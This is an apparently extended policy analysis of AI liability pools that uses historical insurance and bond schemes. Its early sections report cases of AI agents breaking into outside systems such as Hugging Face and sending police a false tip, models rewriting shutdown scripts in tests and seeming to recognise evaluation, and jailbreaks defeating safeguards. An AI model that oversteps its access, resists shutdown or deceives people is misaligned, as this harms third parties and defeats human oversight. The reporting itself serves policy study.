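*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts, while the best closed model did so in seven of ten. Suppose 100 criminals try such an attack with each model. If the closed model's safeguards stop 95 of them, the remaining five can expect 3.5 successes. Kimi K3's safeguards did not keep the government testers from attempting offensive work, so all 100 criminals might get through, and they could expect 10 successes. At these success rates, the closed model would lead to more successful attacks only if its safeguards stopped fewer than 86 of the 100.

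Ten attempts per model is a small sample, the simulated network had nobody defending it, and the 95% is invented. The comparison also reverses for the hardest attacks. When testers gave the models 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, the leading models managed to run their own code on the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 never did. If a model can't carry out an attack, it doesn't matter how many criminals have a copy. The leading labs are therefore the greater danger when an attack needs the best models, and open developers are the greater danger when it is enough for many people to have a moderately capable one.

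### Accidents at the leading labs in 2026

A model can do damage while its developer is still training or testing it, as well as when criminals use it. The best-documented cases of 2026 come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which would belong to the pool under any of the membership tests.

In July, an agent running on OpenAI's models broke into the model-hosting site Hugging Face. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agent accessed was five datasets, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that by late September, OpenAI had notified dozens of other organisations about misbehaviour by its models. In some cases, the models had posted material on outside websites, and the owners had to clean it up. OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in the most severe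 case it had found. OpenAI's agents had also interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (2026).

Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic reveals Claude "gained unauthorized access" to "real-world systems" during testing* (2026). The company later disclosed a fourth case that its own review had missed (KSL, *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*). In October it reported more incidents, some involving the websites of federal, state and local agencies, and said these had "minimal real-world impact" (Ghaffary, *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*). In one of them, a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip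 about an unsolved murder. The tip arrived on 18 July and Anthropic told the police about it in October, a delay they called unacceptable (The Business Times, *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*).

None of the disclosed damage was close to catastrophic, but the cases show that a leading lab with a large safety staff can lose control of an unreleased model. OpenAI said the main model behind the Hugging Face break-in was a research model for internal use only. A pool that bound developers only at release would not cover such an accident.

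On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the break-in. The state alleges that inadequate testing and safeguards created a public nuisance. It seeks an injunction, an order to fix the problem, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total $400,000, but it might count many violations per incident, which could make the total far higher. The penalties would go to public funds, and the organisations whose systems the agents entered would have to bring their own claims.

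### Who reports incidents

More incidents come to light at companies that disclose them or that investigators watch closely. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 losses of control by the time of the lawsuit but had told state investigators about more than 80. No court has tested the claim, and IBTimes UK notes that the higher number does not mean 80 successful attacks. If the numbers are right, the public knew of only about a third of the incidents at one of the most closely watched companies.

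A developer with no duty to report could have a similar record and publish none of it. Suppose each incident at Lab G, the invented Chinese developer, has a 5% chance of becoming public. After 20 incidents, there would be a 36% chance that none had become public.

Outside investigators uncovered a data security problem at MiniMax, a Chinese developer. Between July and November, the American cybersecurity firm Dragos sent AI services nearly 2 million requests containing secret web links and test logins, then watched for anyone trying to use them. Unidentified parties opened links that had passed through MiniMax's cloud, even where the customer had asked the service to store nothing. The Standard's *Data from Chinese AI firm MiniMax accessed by unidentified parties, researcher says* reports that a Dragos researcher then publicly identified the company. MiniMax replied that its security system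 had collected the links and opened some to check for threats. It said it had stopped doing so and had found no evidence that customers' conversations reached third parties. The problem did not involve a model acting on its own, so it is weak evidence of how well MiniMax controls its models. It does show how much work outsiders may need to do to find a problem that a company has not announced.

The difference in reporting between American and Chinese labs may grow. On 9 October, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies that they must disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, notes that the consequences of failing to do so are unspecified. American labs will probably report more as a result. A lab in Beijing has less to fear from Washington, so its record may look better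 simply because it reports less. A pool that based its charges on the number of reported incidents would therefore penalise the companies that disclose the most.

### What testers found in Chinese and open models

Tests by outsiders are a fairer comparison than disclosures because they do not depend on the developer's honesty. They show the American labs ahead on capability. In April, CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI also believes the gap between American and Chinese models is widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* disputes that the gap is widening. It points out that the centre probably has a political agenda and that an independent index shows a steady gap, though one that still leaves DeepSeek behind.

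The evidence on DeepSeek's care is less favorable. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which covers a later version of the same model, found that the model's dangerous abilities were below those of the best closed and open models in all five areas tested, including cyberattacks, biology and chemistry. The safeguards were much better than the previous version's, but when testers adapted their attacks to get past them, the model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Extra guardrails outside the model recovered 18 to 47 points, but anyone who runs a private copy can leave those out. Concordia AI concluded that lower dangerous capabilities do not necessarily mean lower risk once people are using a model.

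The testers also checked whether the model would let someone switch it off. It rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of the relevant tests without guardrails and in 12% with them. Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group, got a similar result with the newer V4.1 Flash, which disabled shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent. The figure fell to 2% when the testers explicitly told the model to allow the shutdown, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. Both groups saw signs that the models recognised the tests, so behaviour in normal use may differ. DeepSeek paid for Concordia AI's assessment, but Concordia AI says the company had no influence on the findings. Fangcun AI took no money from DeepSeek.

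The Chinese developers stand out on exposure because their models are so widely used. Fangcun AI said that V4.1 Flash processed about 33.6 trillion tokens in the week after its October release on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many models, and was the most-used model there. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are already in wide use across the American economy and that much of that use is hard to track. The committee is campaigning for an American alternative, which gives it a reason to stress the danger, but the OpenRouter figures also suggest wide use.

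The developers with poor safety ratings are not all likely to stay outside a pool. The Future of Life Institute's December 2025 AI Safety Index gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, Meta, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba grades in the D range. xAI and Meta are rich American companies that a pool could easily reach, yet their grades were close to those of the Chinese labs. The grades predate the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, and they rest partly on what companies publish about themselves, which again favours companies that disclose more.

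The claim that the most dangerous developers would stay outside the pool is best supported for misuse of open models, where weak safeguards and wide access matter most. It has little support for accidents involving the most capable systems, because the companies that own those systems are the ones a pool would bind first. Open models gain dangerous abilities some months after closed ones, so members' risks today are a fair guide to outsiders' risks next year.

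### Which banks stayed in the guaranty funds

If companies could choose whether to join a pool, those that joined would differ systematically from those that stayed out. American banking offers a historical test of how they might differ, because between 1908 and 1930 eight states ran funds that repaid the depositors of failed banks with money from the surviving ones.

Kansas let its state-chartered banks decide whether to join its deposit insurance fund. David Wheelock and Subal Kumbhakar (1995), in *Which Banks Choose Deposit Insurance?*, found evidence of adverse selection, meaning that riskier banks were more likely to join. They also found moral hazard among the insured banks. Farm prices collapsed after 1920, many rural banks failed, and the fund asked its members for more money. A member could leave by giving up the bonds it had posted as security, and sound banks had the strongest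 reason to do so. The state repealed the law in 1929, and some depositors never got all their money back.

Oklahoma required its state-chartered banks to join its deposit guarantee fund, but it had no power over banks with a national charter. Depositors liked the guarantee at first, and some national banks took state charters to get it. In 1909 the Columbia Bank and Trust Company failed, after its deposits had grown several times over in about a year. The other members had to pay, and more failures followed. Many banks then switched to national charters. They kept the same building and customers but no longer owed future assessments. Oklahoma abolished the fund in 1923.

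In both states the safer banks tended to leave and the riskier ones to stay, which is the opposite of what critics of an AI pool fear. The reason is that the guarantee helped a bank attract deposits, and a weak bank needed this help most. The same would happen with an AI pool that covered its members' own debts at a flat price. Suppose two labs of equal size each risk causing $40 billion in damages that they would have to pay. The careful lab has a 0.1% chance of doing so each year and the reckless one a 0.5% chance:

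| Lab | Its own expected loss per year | Its half of the total | Gain or loss from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | $40 million | $120 million | Loses $80 million |
| Reckless | $200 million | $120 million | Gains $80 million |

Careful labs would leave the pool if they could, so Erdélyi and Erdélyi recommend compulsory membership for their AI guarantee schemes. They note that few financial guarantee schemes let firms choose whether to join.

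An AI liability pool of the kind Friedman proposes would work differently, because it pays victims only after the responsible lab has run out of assets. The lab goes bankrupt with or without the pool, so even a reckless lab gains little from joining. Safe and unsafe developers alike would then stay out if they could, and the firms outside the pool would be the most mobile rather than the most dangerous. Oklahoma's experience suggests that a legal duty to join does not stop firms from escaping when they can easily change their legal category. An AI developer might change its category by moving abroad, staying under a compute threshold, or publishing its weights if the law exempted open models.

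The banking evidence is limited because the eight states depended heavily on farming, and banks without a guarantee also failed in large numbers in the 1920s. The Kansas comparison is stronger than the others because members and non-members there faced the same slump. Another limit is that examiners could judge much of a bank's risk from its loans and capital, while nobody can judge an AI lab's risk from its accounts.

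### Whether membership would change an outsider

A pool might make a developer safer by putting its money at risk or by inspecting its work. Financial risk is a weak incentive for a developer with little to lose, although depositing security in advance would give it more to lose.

Inspection looks more promising. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI's assessment without any pool requiring it, so at least one Chinese developer is willing to let outsiders test its models and publish the results. The testers found the newer model substantially safer than its predecessor. A pool could require every member to undergo such tests and to keep guardrails on in its hosted services. In Concordia AI's shutdown tests, the guardrails reduced failures by 70%. But membership would not affect private copies of a published model, and a military laboratory is unlikely to admit inspectors from a foreign pool.

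A pool could reduce the total risk of catastrophe even if outsiders did not change at all. The size of the reduction would depend on how the risk is split between members and outsiders, which nobody knows. Suppose that members together have a 0.3% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and outsiders have a 0.2% chance. If the pool cut the members' risk by a third, the total would fall by a fifth, from 0.5% to 0.4%. If the members' chance were only 0.1% and the outsiders' 0.4%, the same cut would reduce the total by less than 7%.

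The pool could also increase the total danger by driving customers to outsiders. In the first case, this would happen if customers who left the members raised the outsiders' chance from 0.2% to more than 0.3%. That would take a large shift, but cheap open models are already popular, and they would become more so if the pool noticeably raised members' prices.

### Paying for an outsider's disaster

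A pool can compensate people harmed by a developer that does not belong to it. British motor insurers have done this for victims of uninsured drivers since 1946 through the Motor Insurers' Bureau. Every company that sells motor insurance in the United Kingdom must belong to the Bureau, which also compensates people injured by untraced drivers. The insurers contribute in proportion to their motor business and pass the cost on to their customers, so insured drivers ultimately pay the compensation, which comes to hundreds of millions of pounds a year.

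The Bureau can pursue uninsured drivers for the money it has paid out, though many of them have little money. It has also built a national database of insured vehicles, which the police use to find and seize uninsured cars. Insurers had a reason to help build it because uninsured drivers cost them money.

The international oil pollution funds collect from a different group, companies such as refineries that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year. These companies profit from the trade without owning the ships, and they are easy to find, unlike a shipowner hiding behind shell companies. The 1992 Fund compensates victims of a tanker spill when the shipowner's insurance is missing or too small. Total compensation for each spill, including whatever the owner pays, is limited to 203 million Special Drawing Rights (about $280 million), or 750 million (just over $1 billion) in countries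 that have joined a supplementary fund.

In February 2024, the barge *Gulfstream* overturned off Tobago and polluted the coast. The barge had no known insurance and its owner was hard to identify. Fishermen, hotels and the island's authorities could still claim from the 1992 Fund, because Trinidad and Tobago had joined it.

An AI pool could have a similar duty. Suppose an outsider with no money causes a disaster that leaves a residual loss of $40 billion. All five members of the example pool can pay this time, so their weights add up to 100. Lab A owes $12 billion, B $10 billion, C $8 billion, D $6 billion and E $4 billion.

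Victims would clearly gain, because a hospital shut down by an AI attack needs the money whoever trained the model. The members would also have a new reason to worry about outsiders, since a 0.2% yearly chance of such a disaster would give them an expected cost of $80 million a year. A $20 million programme to test popular open models, warn their users and report dangerous versions to hosting sites would be worthwhile if it halved that chance, because it would save $40 million. Lab A would save only $12 million, so it would not pay for the programme alone, and the pool would have to charge all the members.

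Members could fairly object that they had no control over the outsider. If Lab C causes a disaster, Lab A has at least had the chance to inspect C and complain about its practices, but it has no such access to Lab G. Parliament does make insured drivers pay for accidents caused by uninsured drivers, whom they cannot control either. Each driver's share is too small to bankrupt them, though, whereas a $4 billion bill might bankrupt Lab E.

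The House Homeland Security Committee claims that much of the apparent progress in Chinese AI rests on capabilities taken from American models. Pool members could call this a further injustice, since they would be paying for the misuse of work stolen from them. A victim could reply that the members were best placed to stop the copying, and that having to pay would give them a reason to guard their models better.

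The free-riding objection is harder to answer. Lab E would save an expected $25 million a year by staying outside. If the pool pays E's victims anyway, the government has less reason to force E to join, and E's customers have less reason to insist on it. A statute could let the pool take all of an outsider's assets before the pool's members had to pay, and also claim the contributions the outsider had avoided, plus a surcharge. That would deter a rich outsider but not one with few assets to take.

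Customers can put pressure on outsiders of both kinds. The Motor Insurers' Bureau can refuse to compensate a passenger who knew the driver was uninsured. An AI pool could likewise refuse, or pay less to, a company that knowingly built its business on an outsider's model, while still paying bystanders in full. But a customer may not know which model a product uses. The Decoder reports that the coding company Cursor built its own model on top of a Chinese open-weight one. According to The Standard, Washington is considering whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese AI. Such a rule would make it easier to show what a customer knew.

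The pool would also need a lower limit on payouts for outsiders' disasters than for members'. With a limit of $10 billion, A would owe $3 billion and E $1 billion. Victims would then be $30 billion short unless the government paid. That is a poor result for a large disaster, but members could plan for the bill and would still have a reason to watch outsiders. It seems better than no cover or unlimited cover, which might drive out the weaker members.

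### A levy in place of membership

A government could avoid the question of who belongs to a pool by taxing an activity instead. Erdélyi and Erdélyi describe a proposal by a legal scholar, Pearl, for a fund to compensate people injured by self-driving cars. Buyers and sellers would both pay a tax on each sale to finance it. Manufacturers could take part only if they paid their share and joined programmes to exchange data and improve designs. Victims could accept the fund's compensation or sue, but not both. Erdélyi and Erdélyi would charge only the industry, because their own scheme is meant to change how developers behave.

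A levy on computing power would be fairly easy to collect from the companies that sell AI chips or rent them out. With a 0.5% yearly chance of a $40 billion residual loss, the expected cost is $200 million a year. If developers spent $200 billion a year on computing in the country, a levy of 0.1% would cover it. Lab F, which has spent billions and sold almost nothing, would pay from its first large purchase. A foreign lab would pay when it rented American machines, though not when it used its own at home. However, the computing power needed to build a model with a given level of danger falls every year, so the levy collected on such a model would keep falling too.

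A levy on AI sales would reach a foreign service such as DeepSeek's when Americans paid for it, but it would miss free downloads and labs with no product. It would also charge a harmless translation tool at the same rate as a model that could help design a weapon. Officials could avoid this by sorting products by risk, but that would bring back many of the disputes about membership.

| Way of raising money | Who would pay | Who would escape | Effect on safety |
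|---|---|---|---|
| Assessments on members, for members' disasters only | Developers bound by the pool | All outsiders | Members have a reason to watch one another |
| Assessments on members, for outsiders' disasters too | Developers bound by the pool | All outsiders, unless the pool recovers money from them | Members also have a reason to watch outsiders |
| Levy on computing power | Anyone who buys or rents taxed machines | Labs with machines abroad; efficient labs pay little | Discourages large training runs, careful or not |
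| Levy on AI sales | Paying customers and sellers | Free models and labs without products | Very little |

Either levy would collect money slowly. At $200 million a year, the fund would need 200 years to reach $40 billion. Erdélyi and Erdélyi prefer to collect money in advance, partly because they thought in 2020 that a shock large enough to drain such a fund was very unlikely in AI. But a catastrophe pool is meant to cover that kind of shock, so the fund would need permission to borrow from the Treasury, as the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation can. Raising the levy to 1% after the disaster would bring in $2 billion a year, enough to repay a $40 billion loan in 20 years, before interest.

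A levy gives companies no reason to look into a competitor's safety, because one lab's failure adds very little to another's bill. A levy is more useful for harm that no member could have prevented. A country could make members pay for each other's disasters and use a small levy on computing power to pay for disasters caused by outsiders. Lab E would then face no sudden bill for an outsider's model, but members would have less reason to police outsiders.

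### When nobody knows whose model caused the harm

A pool that paid only for disasters caused by its members' models would need proof that a member's model was responsible, which may be impossible to get after an attack with a private copy. Even when investigators know which model was involved, the law is unsettled. Eastland reports that few precedents establish who pays when an AI agent causes damage, and that a model's behaviour depends on both the company that built it and the customer who uses it.

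Suppose investigators trace an attack to one of two models, with a 60% chance that it was Lab B's and a 40% chance that it was Lab G's open model. Civil courts usually ask which explanation is more likely than not, so Lab B would owe all $40 billion in damages. If three models were equally likely, no developer would owe anything. A small change in the evidence could therefore determine whether a developer owes the full amount or nothing.

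American courts have occasionally divided liability among possible culprits instead. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the plaintiff said a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy had given her cancer, but she could not identify the company that had made the pills. The California Supreme Court allowed claims against the manufacturers in proportion to their shares of the market. That was reasonable because the pills were nearly identical. But AI models differ greatly in what they can do, as the simulated network attack shows, and a free model has no sales from which to calculate a market share.

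Dividing the damages according to the probability that each developer caused the disaster would suit AI better. B would owe 60% of the $40 billion, or $24 billion. The pool could treat the remaining $16 billion as damage caused by an outsider, and B would pay a quarter of that, for a total of $28 billion. The investigators' percentages would be rough, and B would dispute them, but a small error would change B's bill only slightly.

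Shared payment for unattributed harm also creates a bad incentive. If investigators prove that B's model caused the disaster, B owes $40 billion. If they can't tell whose model caused it, the five members share the cost and B owes $10 billion. If B has the money to pay the full $40 billion, it could therefore save $30 billion by keeping poor records. The statute should require members to keep secure logs of how customers use their most capable models, and presume that a member's model was involved if its logs are missing. These rules would not work for an open model running on a stranger's computer.

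The oil funds show that a scheme can pay without identifying who caused the harm. In February 2021, lumps of tar washed up along much of Israel's coast. The 1992 Fund agreed to pay compensation on the basis that the oil had come from a passing tanker, without having to establish which one. Claimants still had to show that the pollution came from a tanker. Victims of an AI disaster would similarly need to show that a highly capable AI model had made the attack possible. That may be difficult, because a skilled human gang could carry out many of the same attacks with ordinary software. If the pool accepted every claim in which an attacker had asked a chatbot for help, its members would soon be paying for ordinary cybercrime.

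## Whether a pool would entrench its members

A pool could most easily bind the developers that already lead the market, and critics of joint safety schemes suspect that such schemes help the leaders stay there. Members would owe billions for disasters they did not cause, but they might also get things that a competitor could not buy elsewhere. Whether membership would help them on balance depends largely on how the pool charges its members and whether a lab can do business without joining.

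### How membership could protect the leading labs

Every member would have to pay auditors, keep secure logs and answer the pool's questions, and much of this work costs about the same for a small lab as for a large one. If it came to $20 million a year, it would take 0.03% of revenue at a lab that earns $65 billion and 20% at one that earns $100 million. Cohere, a Toronto company that builds models for businesses, had reportedly reached $240 million in annual recurring revenue, according to BetaKit's *Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst wants to build more Canadian, less Silicon Valley-centric AI*. The same cost would take about 8% of that. A tier with lighter requirements could spare the smallest labs, but a growing company would eventually leave it and face the full requirements.

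Members might also control who joins. The single mutual that Trout favours could reject a lab, which would then have no other insurer to try. If the law barred uninsured labs from selling models, the lab's competitors would in effect decide whether it could sell its own.

Members would have financial reasons both to admit competitors and to exclude them. In the earlier example, keeping Lab E out of the pool raises Lab A's share of a $40 billion loss by about $2.1 billion. If that loss has a 0.5% chance of occurring each year, excluding E has an expected cost to A of about $11 million a year. A would therefore benefit from admitting E if E could keep selling without belonging. But if exclusion put E out of business and A won $100 million of its annual sales at a 20% profit margin, A would gain $20 million a year, more than exclusion costs it. Letting members control admission is therefore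 dangerous if developers must belong to the pool to sell.

The members could exclude a competitor without formally refusing it. For example, a rule requiring every lab to monitor its customers' use in real time would be easy for OpenAI to follow and impossible for a developer that publishes its weights. There may be good safety reasons for such a rule, so an outsider would find it hard to tell whether the members adopted it for safety or to keep competitors out.

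Pool members would read each other's incident reports and learn about faults before suffering from them, while an outsider would have to find the same faults alone. The shared files could also be commercially useful, since Lab A would learn from a safety review of Lab B's next model roughly what B was about to release and when. Any antitrust exemption for the pool would have to bar members from discussing prices and customers. Release dates would be harder to exclude, because the exemption might be meant to allow members to jointly delay a dangerous model.

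A limit on liability is also worth money. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2008 that the Price-Anderson cap was worth about $600,000 a year per reactor, less than 1% of the cost of nuclear power. That would be about $57 million a year for today's roughly 95 reactors. The per-reactor estimate depends on the chance of an accident whose damages exceed the cap, which is very uncertain, and an academic estimate from 1998 was nearly four times as high. Even the higher figure is small for a power station. Every licensed large reactor gets the same protection, old or new, so the cap favours nuclear power over other sources of electricity more than it favours existing operators over newcomers.

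An AI cap could be worth far more, and mostly to the richest labs. Suppose Lab A has $200 billion and a 0.1% chance each year of causing $120 billion in damage. If the law capped its liability at $20 billion, A would save an expected $100 million a year. It would owe an expected $75 million a year for other members' disasters (0.5% of $15 billion), so joining the pool would leave it $25 million a year better off. Lab E, with $8 billion, would save nothing, because bankruptcy already limits its losses to less than the cap. It would still owe an expected $25 million a year for other members' disasters. If A did cause its disaster, victims or taxpayers would bear the $100 billion that A no longer had to pay.

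Finally, membership might reassure customers and officials. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a testing body for frontier models. He said that being tested would show that a lab matters, which he called "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset to have", according to the South African news site TechCentral. A hospital choosing between two models might treat the pool's certificate as proof of safety, even if the uncertified lab was just as careful.

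Official standing does not guarantee good treatment from the government. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, and the company had to take them offline for everybody until 1 July, according to Observer's *Inside Cohere’s $20 Billion Sovereignty Bet, With Co-Founder Nick Frosst* (2026). Still, leading labs get to help write rules. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that broadly welcomes the White House accord, complains that smaller companies were excluded when the large ones agreed to commitments that may eventually apply to everyone.

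### Reasons to stay outside

A lab outside the pool avoids the paperwork and other labs' bills. Suppose a pool uses the states' $500 million revenue threshold, and joining costs a lab $20 million a year in fixed costs plus $25 million in expected assessments. With a 20% profit margin, a lab just under the threshold makes about $100 million a year. After joining, it would need about $725 million in revenue to make the same profit. A lab that expected $600 million in revenue would make more profit by turning customers away to stay under the threshold.

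Companies respond to thresholds like this. French law adds a set of duties when a business reaches 50 employees, and an unusually large number of French businesses have 49. But a fast-growing AI lab would have only a weak incentive to stay below the threshold. If its revenue tripled every year, it would grow from $500 million to $725 million in about four months, and its investors would be unlikely to want it to stop. Staying below the threshold would be more attractive to a lab with a stable business, or to one whose investors feared a sudden $5 billion bill more than slow growth.

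A lab could also divide itself among several companies, move abroad, or sell a dangerous model to a firm with few assets. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found signs of the last method among American oil and gas producers, who must plug a well when they finish with it. Wells that earned little were especially likely to be transferred and to go to companies with lower revenue. The transferred wells later produced about as much as others, but their owners were less likely to plug them. That pattern fits sellers trying to avoid clean-up costs, although some buyers may run old wells more cheaply.

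A lab that avoids the pool by limiting its revenue does not necessarily help competition. If it holds its revenue at $499 million, it pays nothing to the pool but never seriously threatens a company that earns $65 billion.

### How the charge changes the balance

Under a flat charge, the four surviving members would split Lab C's $40 billion residual loss equally, paying $10 billion each. Lab A would pay $5 billion less than under the risk weights, and Lab E $5 billion more. Small labs that had to join would subsidise large ones, so entrenchment should be the stronger effect. Labs that could stay below the membership threshold would do so, leaving the leaders with fewer growing rivals.

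A risk-based charge would be close to neutral between large and small labs, although fixed costs would still give large labs some advantage. A small, careful lab would owe little and have little reason to avoid the pool. The main worry is that reckless labs, which the pool most needs to cover, would try to avoid it because their charges would be high.

A high cap changes little, but a low one can be worth more to a rich lab than everything it pays into the pool, as in A's case. The leading labs would then want to join, while small labs would still want to stay out.

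| Terms of membership | Lab A (large) | Lab E (small) | Stronger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat charge | Pays less than its share of the risk | Pays more than its share | Entrenchment where joining is compulsory; avoidance near the threshold |
| Risk-based charge | Pays for the risk it creates | Pays little if careful | Avoidance, mainly by risky labs |
| Low liability cap | May gain from membership | Gains nothing from the cap | Entrenchment |

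### What a bond requirement did to Texas oil producers

The best evidence on how such rules change an industry comes from Texas. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) studied a law that made it harder for oil and gas producers to escape environmental costs through bankruptcy. A bankrupt operator can leave behind an orphan well, an unplugged well with no solvent owner, which may leak into groundwater until the state pays to seal it.

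The Texas legislature passed the law in June 2001. Until then, most producers could pay a small fee instead of providing real security. The law required each producer to provide a bond, a letter of credit or a cash deposit, options that still appear in Section 91.104 of the Texas Natural Resources Code. A blanket bond for all of a company's wells had to cover $25,000 for up to 10 wells, $50,000 for 11 to 99, and $250,000 for 100 or more. A company with 5,000 wells therefore needed only $50 of cover per well. The price of a bond also depended on the company's ability to pay and its safety record, which insurers assessed, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019).

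Each producer had to comply with the rule when it renewed its yearly licence between March 2002 and February 2003. The regulator had assigned the renewal months long before, so companies could not choose theirs. Boomhower could therefore compare companies that already had a bond with similar ones that did not need one yet. He also compared Texas with Louisiana to check that a fall in the oil price or some other national event had not caused the changes.

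About 5% to 7% of producers left the industry because of the rule, on top of those that would have left anyway. With roughly 6,000 renewals a year, that is 300 to 400 companies. Most were tiny. The smallest fifth of Texas producers had yearly revenue of less than about $27,000, and the largest fifth had more than $1 million. Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* gives the share of established producers that left in each year:

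| Size of producer | Year before the rule | Year the rule took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% |
| All producers | 9.2% | 14.9% |

The next year, the overall rate fell to 5.5%, so the rule seems to have caused one wave of departures and no lasting decline. The companies with the worst environmental records were among those that left.

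Larger producers with better records took over most of the oil output. Among the smallest three-fifths of companies, 15.6% of leases (the rights to produce at a site) went to a new operator during the year, compared with 9% in the surrounding years. For their most productive leases, the figure rose from 3.9% to 12.8%. The smaller producers that got a bond cut their own output by about 5%, and some expensive production stopped altogether. Boomhower thinks the social cost may have been greater than the benefit in some of those cases.

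Environmental damage fell. Companies leaving the industry left about 16 orphan wells a month before the rule and about 3 a month afterwards. Violations of water protection rules fell by about a quarter overall and by a third among the smaller producers. Blowouts (uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well) per drilling rig fell by 69%, or by 51% when Boomhower used Louisiana as a comparison. The blowout figures are the least certain because he could not reliably match the records to individual companies.

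Large companies gained ground in Texas, as critics of a pool would predict. But many of the companies that lost ground had been competing partly by leaving their clean-up costs to the public, so losing them as competitors is a benefit of the rule. Boomhower himself calls financial assurance "an important regulatory tool in dangerous industries", according to UC San Diego's *Assistant Professor Judd Boomhower on Environmental Damage Regulation*.

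The Texas oil industry differs from AI in important ways. Texas producers sell oil at a price set by a much bigger market, so the survivors could not charge more after 300 competitors left. In an industry with five to ten leading labs, losing even one could raise prices or slow research. The Texas producers also bought security only for their own wells and owed nothing for anyone else's. The study is therefore good evidence about requiring proof of financial responsibility, but provides little evidence about sharing competitors' losses. A careful small producer might also have left because a bond cost more than the risk it covered. That is more likely when an insurer has to spend money studying a small customer, or when it demands the full amount in cash.

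The rule also became less adequate over time. By the 2015 financial year, bonds from bankrupt producers covered less than 16% of what Texas spent on plugging wells, according to *A Cleaner Path for Oil in Texas* (2020), a report by the campaign group Environment Texas. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported nearly 8,900 wells without a working owner, and the state must start enforcing stricter plugging rules in September 2027. An AI pool that set its security in fixed dollar amounts would have the same problem much sooner, because the labs and the damage they could cause are growing much faster than Texas wells.

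### The ship insurers and the European Commission

The International Group of ship insurers is closer to a pool, because its clubs share large claims. It is also an obvious target for a competition authority, because the clubs agreed on how much cover to offer, bought reinsurance together and limited how far one club could undercut another to win a shipowner's business.

The European Commission first exempted these agreements from competition law in 1985. In the 1990s, after Greek shipowners complained, the Commission objected that every club had to offer the same cover of about $18 billion per claim, which left nobody to serve owners who wanted less. The clubs reduced the figure to $4.25 billion and gave themselves more freedom to compete on running costs. The Commission renewed the exemption in 1999 for ten years.

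The European Commission opened a second investigation into the International Group of P&I Clubs in 2010. This time it suspected that the claims-sharing and reinsurance rules weakened competition between the clubs and kept out insurers that did not belong to the Group. It closed the case in 2012 without finding a breach because its inquiries had not confirmed those suspicions, but this did not establish that the rules were harmless. The Group kept its claims-sharing after both long investigations.

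The $18 billion dispute is the more useful precedent for AI. A pool that accepts every applicant can still shut out smaller competitors by requiring more cover than they need. A regulator should therefore approve the required amount and consider whether a smaller lab could safely carry less.

### The 2026 dispute over a standards body

The most open argument about entrenchment in AI concerns a body that Hassabis proposed, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that American brokers fund and the government oversees. The new body would test frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It would not pay for disasters, but a pool could easily make passing its tests a condition of membership. Labs would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. If the tests worked well,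 passing them could become a condition of selling in the United States.

The body would decide which models count as frontier models. It would set threshold scores on a group of tests and update them as the technology improved, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Future is not yet written’*. The rules would cover any model that reached those scores, wherever it came from and whether or not its weights were public. Some reports say start-ups would be exempt, but Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI* describes a narrower exemption for *non-frontier* models built by start-ups or academic institutions. Under that version, a start-up's frontier model would still be covered.

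The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI praised the plan within a day. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that someone should test the models but preferred a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe ones. By 15 September, OpenAI had said it was working on the body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*.

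In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, published two days earlier, chief executive Aidan Gomez accepts that AI is risky and needs guardrails, but he objects to letting a few dominant companies write the safety rules, set the pace of progress and receive relief from competition law while they do it. He calls this "a cartel by any other name". Karadeglia and Lord (2026) reported in *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* that he told an investment conference that Amodei's request for looser antitrust rules should raise red flags, and that the public and governments should find the answers in consultation with industry.

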